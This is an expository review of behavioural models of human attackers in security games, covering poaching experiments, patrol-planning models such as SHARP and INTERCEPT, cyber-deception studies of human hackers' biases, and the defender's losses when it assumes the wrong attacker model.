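Expected payoff had the worst score of the nine models in every experiment. SUQR scored better each time, though only barely in the first experiment. It is unclear whether SUQR fits better than the model in the second row, because Cui and John's commentary ranks the two in the opposite order from their published scores in the second and third experiments. Either way, people avoided well-guarded gates more than expected payoff can explain. The scores measure how well each model fits the choices used to estimate it, not how well it would predict a new game.

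The fitted weights also varied between these experiments. With the weights scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, SUQR's weight on coverage was 0.32, 0.42 and 0.16 in the three experiments, and its weight on the attacker's penalty was 0.24, 0.23 and 0.67. Estimates of attitudes to risk also depended on the model. Cui and John found the same players risk-averse when they added a risk parameter to expected payoff and risk-seeking when they added one to SUQR, so it would be unwise to treat such a parameter as a personality trait of the attacker.

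Players in the last two experiments also gave the defender's payoffs surprisingly heavy weight, about as much as their own. Cui and John had expected some attackers to give up part of their reward to hurt the defender. Spite could explain the result, but players may also simply use every number on the screen. In Nguyen and colleagues' five-feature version, the weights on the defender's reward and penalty were both positive, so a larger loss for the defender made an attack slightly less likely. That version predicted slightly worse than the one without the defender's payoffs, but its five weights came from only 33 people.

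Cui and John also fitted the models to each person separately. Expected payoff best described only 14 of the 1,049 players. SUQR was the best model for the most people in the first experiment (28 of 102), and the model with five separately weighted features was best for the most people in the other two (282 of 653 and 96 of 294). No model was best for a majority in any experiment. With only 25 to 40 choices per person, some of this variety must be noise, but a single set of weights for a whole population probably describes an average of several kinds of attacker.

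## Repeated attacks: learning from success and failure

In the main guards-and-treasure experiments, players did not see their results until the end. Real poachers, illegal fishermen and thieves find out whether an attack worked, and many return. The defender can use earlier attacks to predict later ones, but the attackers are also learning and may change their behavior.

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) ran the first security-game experiment in which the same people attacked repeatedly over several weeks. They found that a model that does well in one-off games can fail badly when a defender relies on it early in a repeated game.

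### The poaching game

Players took the role of poachers setting a snare for a hippopotamus. A map divided the park into 25 cells, and nine rangers protected one cell each. Colours ranged from green for lightly guarded cells to red for heavily guarded ones, and players could select a cell to see its exact coverage, reward and penalty.

The park held 96 animals, clustered in the centre in one version, near the edges in another, and scattered at random in two more. A successful poacher earned the number of animals in the cell minus a deduction for distance, while the defender lost the full number. The penalty for getting caught was the same in every cell, as Kar, Fang and colleagues note in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, a workshop paper on the same experiment.

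Each model had its own group of Mechanical Turk workers, who played up to five rounds. In the first round the rangers used maximin, because there were no data yet. Before each later round, the researchers fitted the model to the attacks so far, computed a new coverage and invited the same people back. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and an average of 38 finished. Players earned 50 cents a round, a bonus for good results and $2.50 for completing all five rounds. The 20 settings took 46 weeks.

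### When the model predicted that poachers like guards

In the first round, players avoided the most heavily guarded cells and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage. SUQR, the weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty, failed to capture this behaviour. Its fitted weights were 2.876 for coverage and −0.186 for reward when the animals were in the centre, and 1.435 and −0.21 when they were near the edges. These weights imply that poachers preferred cells with more rangers and fewer animals. Under the first set, ten extra percentage points of coverage would make a cell a third more attractive.

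Kar and colleagues proved that when the coverage weight is positive, the defender's optimal plan involves no randomness. The model predicts that rangers in fixed cells will attract poachers. With the first set of weights in the three-target example, the defender would keep the guard permanently at A. SUQR then predicts that 80 percent of attackers will go to A and that the defender will earn 2.6. A perfectly rational attacker would go to the unguarded B instead, and the defender would lose 3.

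The design of the first round probably contributed to this failure. Maximin puts more coverage where the defender has more to lose, so the cells with more animals were also better guarded. This made it hard to separate the animals' attraction from the rangers' deterrent effect. The data cannot determine the weight on the penalty at all, because a penalty that is the same everywhere cancels out of the logit formula.

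Kar and colleagues suspected a different cause. SUQR assumes that each extra percentage point of coverage has the same effect, whether it raises coverage from 5 to 6 percent or from 50 to 51. They replaced the coverage x with a weighted version,

f(x) = δx^γ / [δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ],

where δ raises or lowers the curve and γ sets its shape. If γ is below 1, the curve is an inverted S, as in prospect theory. If γ is above 1, it is an ordinary S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

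With this change, the coverage weight became negative, as common sense suggests, and the fitted curve was S-shaped, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. In one fit, δ was 1.2 and γ was 1.6, so a coverage of 0.2 counted as 0.12 and a coverage of 0.8 as 0.92.

Kar and colleagues also found that using the number of animals and the distance as separate features, instead of combining them into one reward, roughly halved the model's squared prediction error. The error fell from 0.197 to 0.103 in the first park and from 0.207 to 0.114 in the second.

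### How SHARP uses past results

The players also reacted to their own results. Of those who had succeeded in one round, 75 percent attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52 percent of those who had failed. Cells count as similar if they have nearly the same coverage, number of animals, penalty and distance, so a player could move across the map and still attack a similar cell.

But success was not randomly assigned. People who chose lightly guarded cells succeeded more often, and they may also have had more cells like these to choose from in the next round. Among players who attacked equally guarded cells, comparing those who happened to meet a ranger with those who didn't would give a less biased estimate of the effect of success.

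Kar and colleagues built this reaction into a model called SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting). SHARP starts from SUQR with the weighting curve and adjusts the utility of each type of cell in four steps.

1. The vulnerability of a type of cell in one round is V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures). It runs from −1, if every attack failed, to 1, if every attack succeeded.
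2. Its attractiveness, A, is the average of its vulnerabilities over all rounds so far.
3. A discount, d, limits how much this history counts. It equals 1 / (total rounds − rounds played), so in a five-round game it rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1.
4. For a type of cell that players have not yet seen, SHARP estimates the vulnerability from the five most similar types they have seen. Closer matches count more, and one that is twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight.

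The adjusted utility is then

S = (1 − dA) × w1 × f(coverage) + (1 + dA) × w2 × animals + (1 + dA) × w3 × penalty + (1 − dA) × w4 × distance.

After a run of successes, coverage and distance deter the attacker less and animals attract him more, while a run of failures has the opposite effect. Kar and colleagues give the example of a cell with coverage 0.25, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4. If every first-round attack on such cells succeeded, the adjustment raises the cell's utility S from about −0.3 to a little over 0.8, which roughly triples its probability of attack relative to that of a cell whose utility stays the same.

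SHARP learns the weights first and applies the adjustment afterwards, which keeps the fitting simple. PASAQ, the algorithm used for the Boston patrols, then computes the coverage. The discount is a cruder part of the design because it depends on the number of rounds left rather than on what the defender has learned, and patrols in a real park have no final round.

### Heavy losses in the second round

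Kar and colleagues compared SHARP with maximin and with three versions of SUQR that all used the weighting curve. Ordinary SUQR uses one set of weights for all attackers. Bayesian SUQR estimates a separate set for each attack, to allow for different kinds of attacker. Robust SUQR also uses many sets of weights, but chooses the coverage with the best worst-case result for the defender across those sets. Researchers had developed the Bayesian version to protect wildlife and the robust version to protect fisheries.

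Patrols were first based on the fitted models in the second round, when all three versions of SUQR scored significantly lower than maximin. In the park with animals near the edges, ordinary SUQR scored −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP.

Some of the models recovered. With the animals in the centre, ordinary SUQR beat maximin from the third round on, and robust SUQR from the fourth. Even there, ordinary SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other two versions never did. Over the five rounds combined, Bayesian SUQR did worst whether the animals were in the centre or near the edges, although it was designed for this kind of repeated game.

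SHARP earned significantly more than the other models throughout, including in the two parks with randomly scattered animals, although its second-round lead over maximin near the edges was tiny. A version without the discount (d = 1) still beat ordinary SUQR but did significantly worse than full SHARP, so accounting for past results and discounting early data both seem to help.

Kar and colleagues argue that the early models failed because the data lacked variety, not because there was too little of it. In the first round, every player saw the same maximin coverage. More players would have shown more precisely how people respond to that coverage, but not how they respond to a very different one. The coverage computed from the fitted model was different, so the model's predictions for it were extrapolations. Players saw a wider range of coverages in rounds 3 to 5, and SUQR improved at about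 the same time. The amount of data was also growing, so this timing supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

The same problem limits theoretical guarantees about learning. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) uses the standard PAC learning framework to study how many observations a defender needs to learn how attackers respond. Such guarantees usually apply to new cases that resemble the training data, and a defender who has just changed the patrols may not face such cases.

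Early losses can be hard to reverse outside the laboratory. A round may last months, and a species may not recover from one bad season. Rangers may also stop trusting the software. Even after the early rounds, the defender can end up short of useful data again, because new construction or newly introduced animals can change a park so much that old data no longer apply. Kar and colleagues give the example of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which faced an oil refinery and the reintroduction of rhinos at the same time.

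Better estimation might reduce the losses without a new behavioural model. In the workshop paper, Kar and colleagues started from a range of possible sets of weights and updated the probability of each set after every round, instead of picking the single best-fitting set by maximum likelihood. One version of this method predicted second-round attacks significantly better than maximum likelihood on four of six existing datasets, and the other version did so on two. Kar and colleagues did not test whether patrols based on these predictions would have earned more.

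*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the original study by adding a rival model based on reinforcement learning, in which attackers also learn from feedback. It finds that this model performs poorly compared with SHARP, so a model that includes learning is not necessarily useful. The article also reports that SHARP did better than its rivals in an experiment with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

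### Thieves on the metro

Many thieves look for opportunities as they move around rather than planning one attack in advance. Abbasi, Short and colleagues studied this behaviour in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (2015), using a game set on a metro with six stations. Players travelled between stations collecting stars, while two officers patrolled three stations each. The screen showed how much of their time the officers spent at each station, but not where they currently were. A player who met an officer got no stars but was not penalised.

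The analysis used data from 167 players, each of whom played four layouts. The game had a 10 percent chance of ending after every visit, which gave players a reason to choose each move carefully. Abbasi and colleagues fitted the models to 70 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Typical error in predicted share of moves |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0.196 |
| Quantal response | 0.187 |
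| SUQR | 0.175 |
| SUQR with separate weights when an officer is in view | 0.170 |
| The same, with a weighting curve | 0.164 |
| The same, with gains and losses in stars relative to the current station | 0.164 |

The ranking resembles that in the earlier experiments, but the differences are small. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the last model was significantly better than quantal response but not than plain SUQR. The weighting curve lowered the error in this sample but may not in another.

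The fitted curve was again S-shaped. Players gave probabilities below about 0.13 too little weight and higher ones too much. They also seemed to value gains more than they disliked losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This second result is weak evidence about attackers who risk punishment, because a "loss" in this game meant only moving to a station with fewer stars.

### Why the curve might be S-shaped

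Two quite different games produced S-shaped curves, as did earlier studies of gambles that Kar and colleagues cite. It is harder to tell whether players actually misjudged the probabilities. The table shows the weights implied by four sets of fitted parameters.

| Stated probability | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory (γ = 0.64) | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
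| Poaching game, SHARP | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Metro game, SUQR | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Metro game, expected payoff | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The last two rows come from the same choices by the same players. When Abbasi and colleagues put the curve into SUQR, γ was 1.6 and the curve was an S. In a quantal model based on expected payoff, γ was 0.6 and the curve was an inverted S, as in prospect theory. The shape therefore depends partly on the rest of the model. The curves in SUQR and prospect theory also measure slightly different things, since the first describes how strongly coverage deters an attack and the second describes how much weight a person gives to an outcome.

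The form of the model cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* reports that the S-shape in the poaching game remained when the curve weighted the outcomes, as in prospect theory, and when Prelec's function replaced the original formula. The prospect-theory version predicted less accurately than the weighted sum of features.

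The map's colours may also have contributed to the S-shape. Players may have used them to sort cells into safe green ones and dangerous red ones, which would produce that shape even if they understood the percentages. But the metro game displayed percentages and bars instead of a coloured map, so the colours don't explain both results.

Another possibility is that people adjust to the probabilities they expect to see. One speaker in the Society for Neuroeconomics' 2025 abstract book reports that changing people's expectations about probabilities changes the shape of their weighting curve. With nine rangers in 25 cells, average coverage was only 0.36, and players saw a limited set of values in each round. This narrow range also means that parts of the fitted curve are based on few choices. However, the curve changed little from the first round to the fourth, even though the range of coverages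 that players had seen grew.

That stability also counts against learning from experience as the main cause of the S-shape. People who learn odds by sampling often give rare events too little weight, as an S-shaped curve does. But the S-shape was already present in the first round, when players had completed only practice games.

The shape of the curve determines whether a little coverage is useful to a defender. In the three-target example, less than 4 percent coverage at C was enough against a prospect-theory attacker. On the curve from the poaching game, attackers treat 4 percent coverage as less than 1 percent, so it would deter almost nobody.

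### Attackers who improve with practice

The first metro experiment could end at random, so players made different numbers of choices. In *Adversaries Wising Up*, Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 191 people, who each made at least 50 attacks. The players fell into three groups, similar to those in an earlier study, *Know Your Adversary* (2016). Some moved to a new station on at most 10 percent of their turns, others on at least 70 percent, and the rest were in between.

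Players who rarely moved mostly stayed at the best station, and their λ was 1.28. Players who were constantly moving chose stations almost at random, with a λ of 0.07. Part of this difference comes from the game, because moving takes time and Abbasi and colleagues measured expected payoff per unit of time.

Over the 50 attacks, more players settled at the best station and the fitted λ rose. This suggests that a λ estimated from beginners will understate how accurately experienced attackers choose. Abbasi and colleagues tried to capture the change by re-estimating quantal response and SUQR after every ten attacks. They also tested instance-based learning, which assumes that people judge each station by the results they remember, and that they recall recent and frequent results most easily. Over all players, every model had an error between 0.23 and 0.25, so instance-based learning predicted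 no better despite its greater psychological detail. Among players who rarely moved, the updated SUQR had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.50 for instance-based learning.

The officers in this game followed the same patrol strategy throughout, so players had a stable pattern to learn. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in MAB* sets human attackers against three defenders who place honeypots, or decoy computers, in a network. The first always uses the same arrangement, which gives a baseline for how quickly people learn when nothing changes. The second chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The third adapts to the attacker's moves, so the pattern the attacker is trying to learn can change.

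## Evidence from poachers and professional hackers

In the laboratory games, researchers set the payoffs, usually displayed the coverage and recorded every attack. Park rangers and network defenders have none of these advantages. Researchers have fitted choice models to the traces that real poachers leave, but other kinds of model have predicted poachers' attacks better. Studies of skilled hackers have mostly looked for particular biases, and almost nobody has fitted a choice model to the hackers' decisions.

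### Snares that nobody finds

Poachers leave snares on the ground, so rangers can collect evidence of attacks without meeting the attackers. But rangers patrol only a small part of a park each day, according to *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, and they can walk past a well-hidden snare. Their records therefore show where they found snares, which may differ from where poachers set them.

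Rangers find a larger share of the snares where they patrol more, which can reverse the apparent effect of patrols. Suppose poachers set snares in 15 percent of months in a heavily patrolled cell and in 30 percent of months in a lightly patrolled one. If rangers find 80 percent of the snares in the first cell and 20 percent in the second, they will record attacks in 12 percent and 6 percent of months. The patrols halve the attacks, but a model fitted to these records would show poachers as twice as likely to attack the heavily patrolled cell. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this error, and rangers who used the model to plan patrols would return to that cell, find more snares and seem to confirm the model.

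CAPTURE, a model that Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues published in 2016, deals with this by estimating two probabilities for each cell:

chance of a recorded attack = chance of an attack × chance that rangers detect it.

Both parts of the model use a logistic curve, the two-option form of the logit rule. Each cell has its own curve because nobody knows how many poachers there are. The chance of an attack also depends on earlier attacks in the cell, much as past success affects the next choice in SHARP. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues fitted the model to 12 years of ranger records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda.

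A recorded rate of 12 percent could mean a 15 percent chance of attack with 80 percent detection, or a 60 percent chance with 20 percent detection. Separating the two probabilities requires assumptions about how terrain and patrols affect each one, and nobody has a complete list of snares to check the model against.

### Decision trees and field tests

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on two years of data from the same park. The paper's own system, INTERCEPT, predicted attacks better than CAPTURE. It combines several decision trees, each of which sorts cells through a series of yes-or-no questions about features such as animal density or distance from a road. It also accounts for attacks in neighbouring cells. Unlike quantal response or SUQR, it has no utility function and does not model how a poacher decides.

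A decision tree can represent combinations that a weighted sum misses, such as a road that matters only where there are many animals. But, like the early models in the poaching game, a tree trained on data from old patrols may predict badly once the rangers change where they patrol.

Rangers tried INTERCEPT for a month and found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that hadn't been set yet. Because the model chose where they patrolled, the trial can't show how much they would have found elsewhere. Gholami, Ford and colleagues ran a better test in *Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017). Over five months, rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometres of the protected area, in places where a later model predicted either high or low snaring. They found more snares and snared animals in the places with high predictions. This shows that a model can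 identify high-risk areas in a real park, although the study didn't test quantal response either.

Planning real patrols involves problems that don't appear on an online map. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), the project behind the Bayesian version of SUQR, first planned patrols on a simple grid. A trial in Uganda showed that such plans could ignore terrain that rangers had to cross on foot. A later version, used in Malaysia, builds routes from features such as ridges and streams.

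### When better predictions don't improve the defence

Researchers often choose between attacker models by their predictive accuracy, assuming that the most accurate model will also produce the best defence. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues tested this assumption in *Beware the Soothsayer* (2015). In earlier security-game experiments, accuracy and defender performance were strongly related. In new experiments where people chose routes through a network, as smugglers might, the relationship was extremely weak. Its strength depended on the structure of the network and on how much of the network was open to attack in the training data.

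*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning* gives a small example of how this can happen. One guard protects three targets worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to a perfectly rational attacker, who gets nothing if caught. The defender values all three equally and should cover them with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). A defender who wrongly estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses exactly this coverage.

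Suppose instead that the estimates are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. Each error is half as large as before, but the recommended coverage becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0.26), which moves some coverage to the third target, where it isn't needed. The attacker chooses one of the first two targets and succeeds 63 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

INTERCEPT's better score is a reason to trust its forecasts more than CAPTURE's, but it does not prove that patrols based on INTERCEPT would prevent more poaching. Showing that would require a trial that compares patrols planned with each model and measures how many snares each group of rangers misses.

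### Decoys and warnings in the Tularosa study

Unlike rangers, network defenders can record almost everything an intruder types. The Tularosa study used such records to examine how skilled attackers respond to deception. About 130 professional red teamers, who attack networks to find weaknesses, tried to penetrate a simulated network. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), some faced decoy machines, some were only told that there might be deception, some had both, and a control group had neither.

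Decoys and warnings both hindered attackers' progress towards real targets. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) reports that attackers who knew about the deception also took much longer to act.

This is good evidence that deception works on skilled people, but it is less informative about their rationality, because a perfectly rational attacker who learns that some machines are fake should also slow down and check. The study measured the effect of deception and did not fit a model of how attackers choose between targets.

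### Learning attackers who ignore good advice

Cleotilde Gonzalez, Edward Cranford and their colleagues have gone further towards a full model of an attacker's choices with instance-based learning, which predicts choices from remembered results. Their main test is the insider attack game, described in *SpeedyIBL* (2021). A player chooses one of six computers after seeing its payoffs and the probability that a defender is monitoring it. The player then sees a signal, which may be false, of whether the computer is being monitored, and decides whether to attack or withdraw. Attacking a monitored computer loses points, attacking an unmonitored one wins points and withdrawing earns zero.

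A defender can design warnings so that a perfectly rational attacker always withdraws after seeing one. In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (2020), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues report that human players attacked far more often than such an attacker would. Their instance-based model reproduced the players' behaviour well. A few lucky attacks can teach a player that warnings are often false, and a player who withdraws never finds out whether the warning was true.

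Instance-based learning is a choice model that has been tested against human decisions. It did well in the insider game, where the signals were fixed and the attackers learned, but in the metro experiments it predicted no better overall than quantal response or SUQR. The players in the insider game were online volunteers, not professional hackers, so the model's success there doesn't show that skilled intruders learn in the same way.

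### Personality in the FlipIt game

A defender might do better with a separate model for each type of attacker. Basak, Černý and colleagues tested this with 155 Mechanical Turk workers in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*. In their version of FlipIt, a game about taking over computers without being noticed, an attacker and a defender fought over six machines for five rounds. Each machine gave its owner a reward every round and had a cost to attack or defend. Before playing, the workers filled out a questionnaire on three traits linked to deceiving and harming others: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

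Basak and colleagues fitted a quantal response model to all participants together and then to separate groups. When they grouped people by how they had played, λ was 0.006, 0.11 and 0.23. An option worth one point more than another was barely more likely to be chosen in the first group, but about a quarter more likely in the third. Some difference was inevitable, because they formed the groups from the same choices they used to estimate λ.

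Using a separate model for each group hardly improved the fit, whether people were grouped by how they played or by personality. Basak and colleagues suspect that a model with one parameter is too simple to capture the differences between groups. Planning for a quantal attacker instead of a rational one raised the defender's expected payoff by a few points on a total of about 150. Using several groups added little or no further benefit, so the experiment supports planning for errors but not collecting personality profiles. These payoffs were calculated against simulated attackers, not measured in new games with people.

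### GAMBiT: sixteen hours inside a simulated company

The largest recent effort to study hackers' biases is ReSCIND, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It aims, among other things, to develop computational models that predict attackers' behaviour (IARPA, *ReSCIND Program BAA*). The most detailed published results come from its GAMBiT project, which Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*.

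Sixty-one people who had passed a cybersecurity test spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company's network. It had 38 machines, 13 of them on the only complete path to the most valuable data. Two groups, of 19 and 22 people, encountered "triggers" designed to exploit a bias. For example, many accounts had names that suggested administrator rights they didn't have, and a password-protected decoy was meant to make people keep going because of the effort they had already put in. The other 20 people attacked the same network without triggers.

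| Outcome | Result with triggers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the network | Lower median | p = 0.0495 |
| Commands aimed at the 13 important machines | 50%, against 68% without triggers | p = 0.003, a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations |
| Security alerts on one early machine | More alerts | p = 0.038 |
| Use of the false administrator accounts | No significant change | |

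The diversion of effort is the strongest result. The effect on progress is harder to judge because most people never got past the second of 12 stages and the p-value is only just below 0.05. The groups also took part in different months, so the triggers may not have caused all of the differences between them.

Individual triggers had very different effects. The one meant to exploit loss aversion was associated with about one standard deviation more alerts, and the password-protected decoy with 0.85 standard deviations fewer. Several triggers were on the same machine, so their effects are difficult to separate.

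### Did the triggers reveal biases?

The loss-aversion trigger was a note with login details that might offer a quick way forward, along with a slower, more reliable alternative. Beltz and colleagues counted immediate use of the login details as biased, reasoning that the slow route feels like a loss of time. Twelve of the 17 people who came across the trigger interacted with it. But trying the quick option first can be rational if the attacker loses little when it fails. To identify loss aversion, a researcher would need to know what the attacker expected to gain and lose from each option.

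The project's measures of loss aversion also conflict with each other. Its automatic detector counts avoiding actions that risk discovery as loss aversion, whereas the trigger is based on the idea that loss aversion leads attackers to take a risky shortcut. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) uses a third measure, the number of times attackers tried to secure lasting access to a machine. The detector counts such attempts as risky, so they indicate less loss aversion.

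Hans and colleagues used a language model to read the notes of 17 attackers and found about 14 such attempts per person. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks made fewer attempts, but the correlation of −0.43 was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.065). Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in network alerts from 33 other GAMBiT attackers and found it in only one person (*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*). Alerts may miss behaviour that notes record, so the measured bias depends heavily on the data source.

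Kim and colleagues also found that four psychological scales predicted how often attackers used 11 kinds of technique. For example, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines more often, relative to how much they scanned the network. But the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumes. This normally makes significance tests too lenient, though Kim and colleagues say it makes theirs more cautious. After a rough correction, two of the four scales are still significant, but none of the 12 individual associations highlighted in the paper is.

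They found no significant effect of expertise or triggers and suggest that thinking style matters more than experience. Their analysis can't support that comparison because it let each psychological scale affect each technique differently, but allowed expertise and triggers only to raise or lower the use of all techniques together. An expert who used one technique more than a novice did, and another less, could look the same as the novice.

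*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* comes closest to quantal response. It describes an earlier model in which an attacker chooses between an aggressive and a stealthy action by the logit rule, with loss aversion built into the utilities. But it doesn't estimate that rule from the GAMBiT data. It runs two bias detectors on 1,583 observations from 29 people, with settings it calls exploratory. The loss-aversion detector had the higher average score (0.44 against 0.21), but only the ambiguity-aversion detector ever scored above 0.5. Neither result shows which detector better predicts an attacker's next action.

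### Mixed results for loss aversion and sunk costs

Other teams in the programme disagree about which biases are useful to a defender. Charles River Analytics reports on its *CIRCE* page that its most effective studies exploited attackers' loss aversion, by threatening access they had already gained, and their tendency to judge machines by appearance. Fry's *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers*, an account of work at GrammaTech, reports that being given access to a machine did not make attackers overvalue it. Nearly all of them stayed on their current target, whether or not the researchers had tried to influence them. Fry considers sunk costs more promising. Both accounts are company summaries without effect sizes, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

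In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) tested loss aversion more directly in a hacking exercise with 17 students. After each success, the students could keep their winnings or risk them on another stage, and none stopped to protect the money. This is a weak test, though, because the potential gains were large relative to the losses. A student holding $5 could win another $10, so even someone who counted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains should have continued if they thought the chance of success was higher than 53 percent.

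The same students also searched a website for eight hidden weaknesses. The six who believed they had finished found about 25 percent fewer weaknesses than the others. This matters to a defender because an attacker who is satisfied too early leaves other weaknesses alone. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to feel satisfied, so satisfaction may not have caused the difference.

Evidence for the sunk cost fallacy comes from a much larger dataset. In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions*, Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed 525,771 answers from 26,716 users of a training site, many of them students. People kept trying after repeated failures even as their chance of success fell. Carreira and colleagues acknowledge that someone may continue because they have made progress or learned something new. On a practice site, another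 attempt may also be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers from An Empirical Study*, Aggarwal, Rubaiyet Nowmi and colleagues (2024) report that attackers also persisted with particular systems after failing on them, and tended to stick with a default choice.

In a newer ReSCIND experiment, *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study*, Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues ran two simulated intrusions in July and August 2025, with 11 to 16 people in each condition. In the first, people facing triggers took 15 hours on average, compared with 4 in the control group. In the second, the averages were 6.9 and 5.9 hours. Results can vary widely with groups this small, and one or two people who left the exercise open could account for much of the first difference.

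### Which laboratory findings held up

The best-supported laboratory finding is that visible features and past attacks help predict where attackers will go. The five-month test in Uganda confirmed this for poachers. The Tularosa and GAMBiT experiments also support the broader idea that a defender can change skilled attackers' behaviour without physically blocking them.

The logit rule did less well. Decision trees predicted poaching better than a model built on the rule, and fitting separate versions of the rule to different personalities brought little benefit in FlipIt. Tests of loss aversion have produced conflicting results, using definitions that contradict one another.

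None of these studies estimated λ, SUQR's weights or a probability weighting curve for professional hackers. The 27 intelligence experts who played the guards-and-treasure game are still the closest substitute, but they saw every payoff and probability on a screen. Fitting one of these models to an intrusion would require a list of the options the attacker noticed and an estimate of how much the attacker valued each one. GAMBiT's publicly available notes and command logs might provide some of this information.

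The most important claim for a defender, that guards placed using a quantal model protect targets better than guards placed using the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, is also untested outside the laboratory. No trial has compared the two against real poachers or hackers.

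## What a wrong attacker model costs the defender

Nobody has shown in the field which attacker model is right, so a defender who relies on any of them is taking a risk. The three-target example illustrates how much a wrong model can hurt the defender. Each row of the table gives the best coverage against one kind of attacker, and the last three columns give the defender's expected payoff from that coverage against each kind.

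| Defender plans for | Coverage of A, B, C | Perfectly rational attacker | Quantal attacker (λ = 0.76) | SUQR attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1 | −1.98 | −8.43 |
| Quantal response | (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) | −0.10 | −0.83 | −2.61 |
| SUQR | (0.41, 0.27, 0.32) | −0.90 | −1.12 | −1.36 |

Mistaking a perfectly rational attacker for a quantal one, or the reverse, loses the defender about the same amount. The quantal coverage falls 1.10 points short of the best possible result against a perfectly rational attacker, and the equilibrium coverage falls 1.15 points short against a quantal one. The equilibrium coverage is much riskier if the attacker follows SUQR, because it then falls 7 points short, while the quantal coverage never falls short by more than 1.25 against any of the three attackers. SUQR's weights probably exaggerate the appeal of unguarded targets,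 but the quantal coverage would still be the safer choice if the equilibrium coverage's true loss were a third as large.

### Payoffs that depend on ties

Even the payoff of 1 in the first row is doubtful, because it depends on the attacker choosing A over the equally attractive B. If attacks split evenly between them, the defender's average payoff is only 0.2.

Rahman and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A quantal attacker chooses tied targets equally often, and as λ grows, attacks on all other targets disappear. The defender's payoff from the equilibrium coverage therefore approaches the plain average over the tied targets, while the standard theory counts on the highest of them. The standard theory overstates the coverage's value by

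highest defender payoff among the tied targets − average defender payoff among them.

In the example, the difference is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It disappears only if the defender gets the same payoff from an attack on any of the tied targets.

The theorem also fits the eight-gate DOBSS game. The standard theory predicted a payoff of 5.8 for the defender, but against human players the defender received about −0.2, close to the average of −0.3 over the eight tied gates.

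The usual remedy is to shift a little coverage so that the attacker strictly prefers the right target. Against a quantal attacker a tiny shift is not enough, because the attacker has to notice the difference. The gap in the attacker's payoffs must be on the order of 1/λ, and the defender gives up some payoff to create it. At λ = 5, the defender earns 0.11 with the equilibrium coverage in the example and 0.62 with the best coverage, which moves almost three percentage points from A to B. At λ = 50, a shift of half a percentage point is enough, and the defender earns 0.94, compared with 0.2 without the shift.

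So a nearly rational attacker doesn't force the defender to accept a low payoff. Rahman and colleagues prove that the defender's best payoff against a quantal attacker approaches the standard theory's value as λ grows, provided that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer the right target while giving up almost no payoff. The loss comes from using a coverage that assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

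### Decoys on a computer network

Rahman and colleagues measured this loss in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines. The defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy at each machine, and the attacker then picks one machine to attack. The payoffs come from eight real software and hardware vulnerabilities, scored with versions 2 and 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public severity scale. The two network sizes and two scoring versions give four games. The larger network contains copies of the same systems, such as three servers with the Log4Shell flaw, so ties between machines are common.

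In each of four games, the best defence against quantal attackers was computed for λ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50. Each defence was then tested against attackers with each of those values, giving 36 combinations per game and 144 in all. The quantal defence beat the strong Stackelberg equilibrium in all of them, even when the λ the defender assumed was a hundred times too high or too low.

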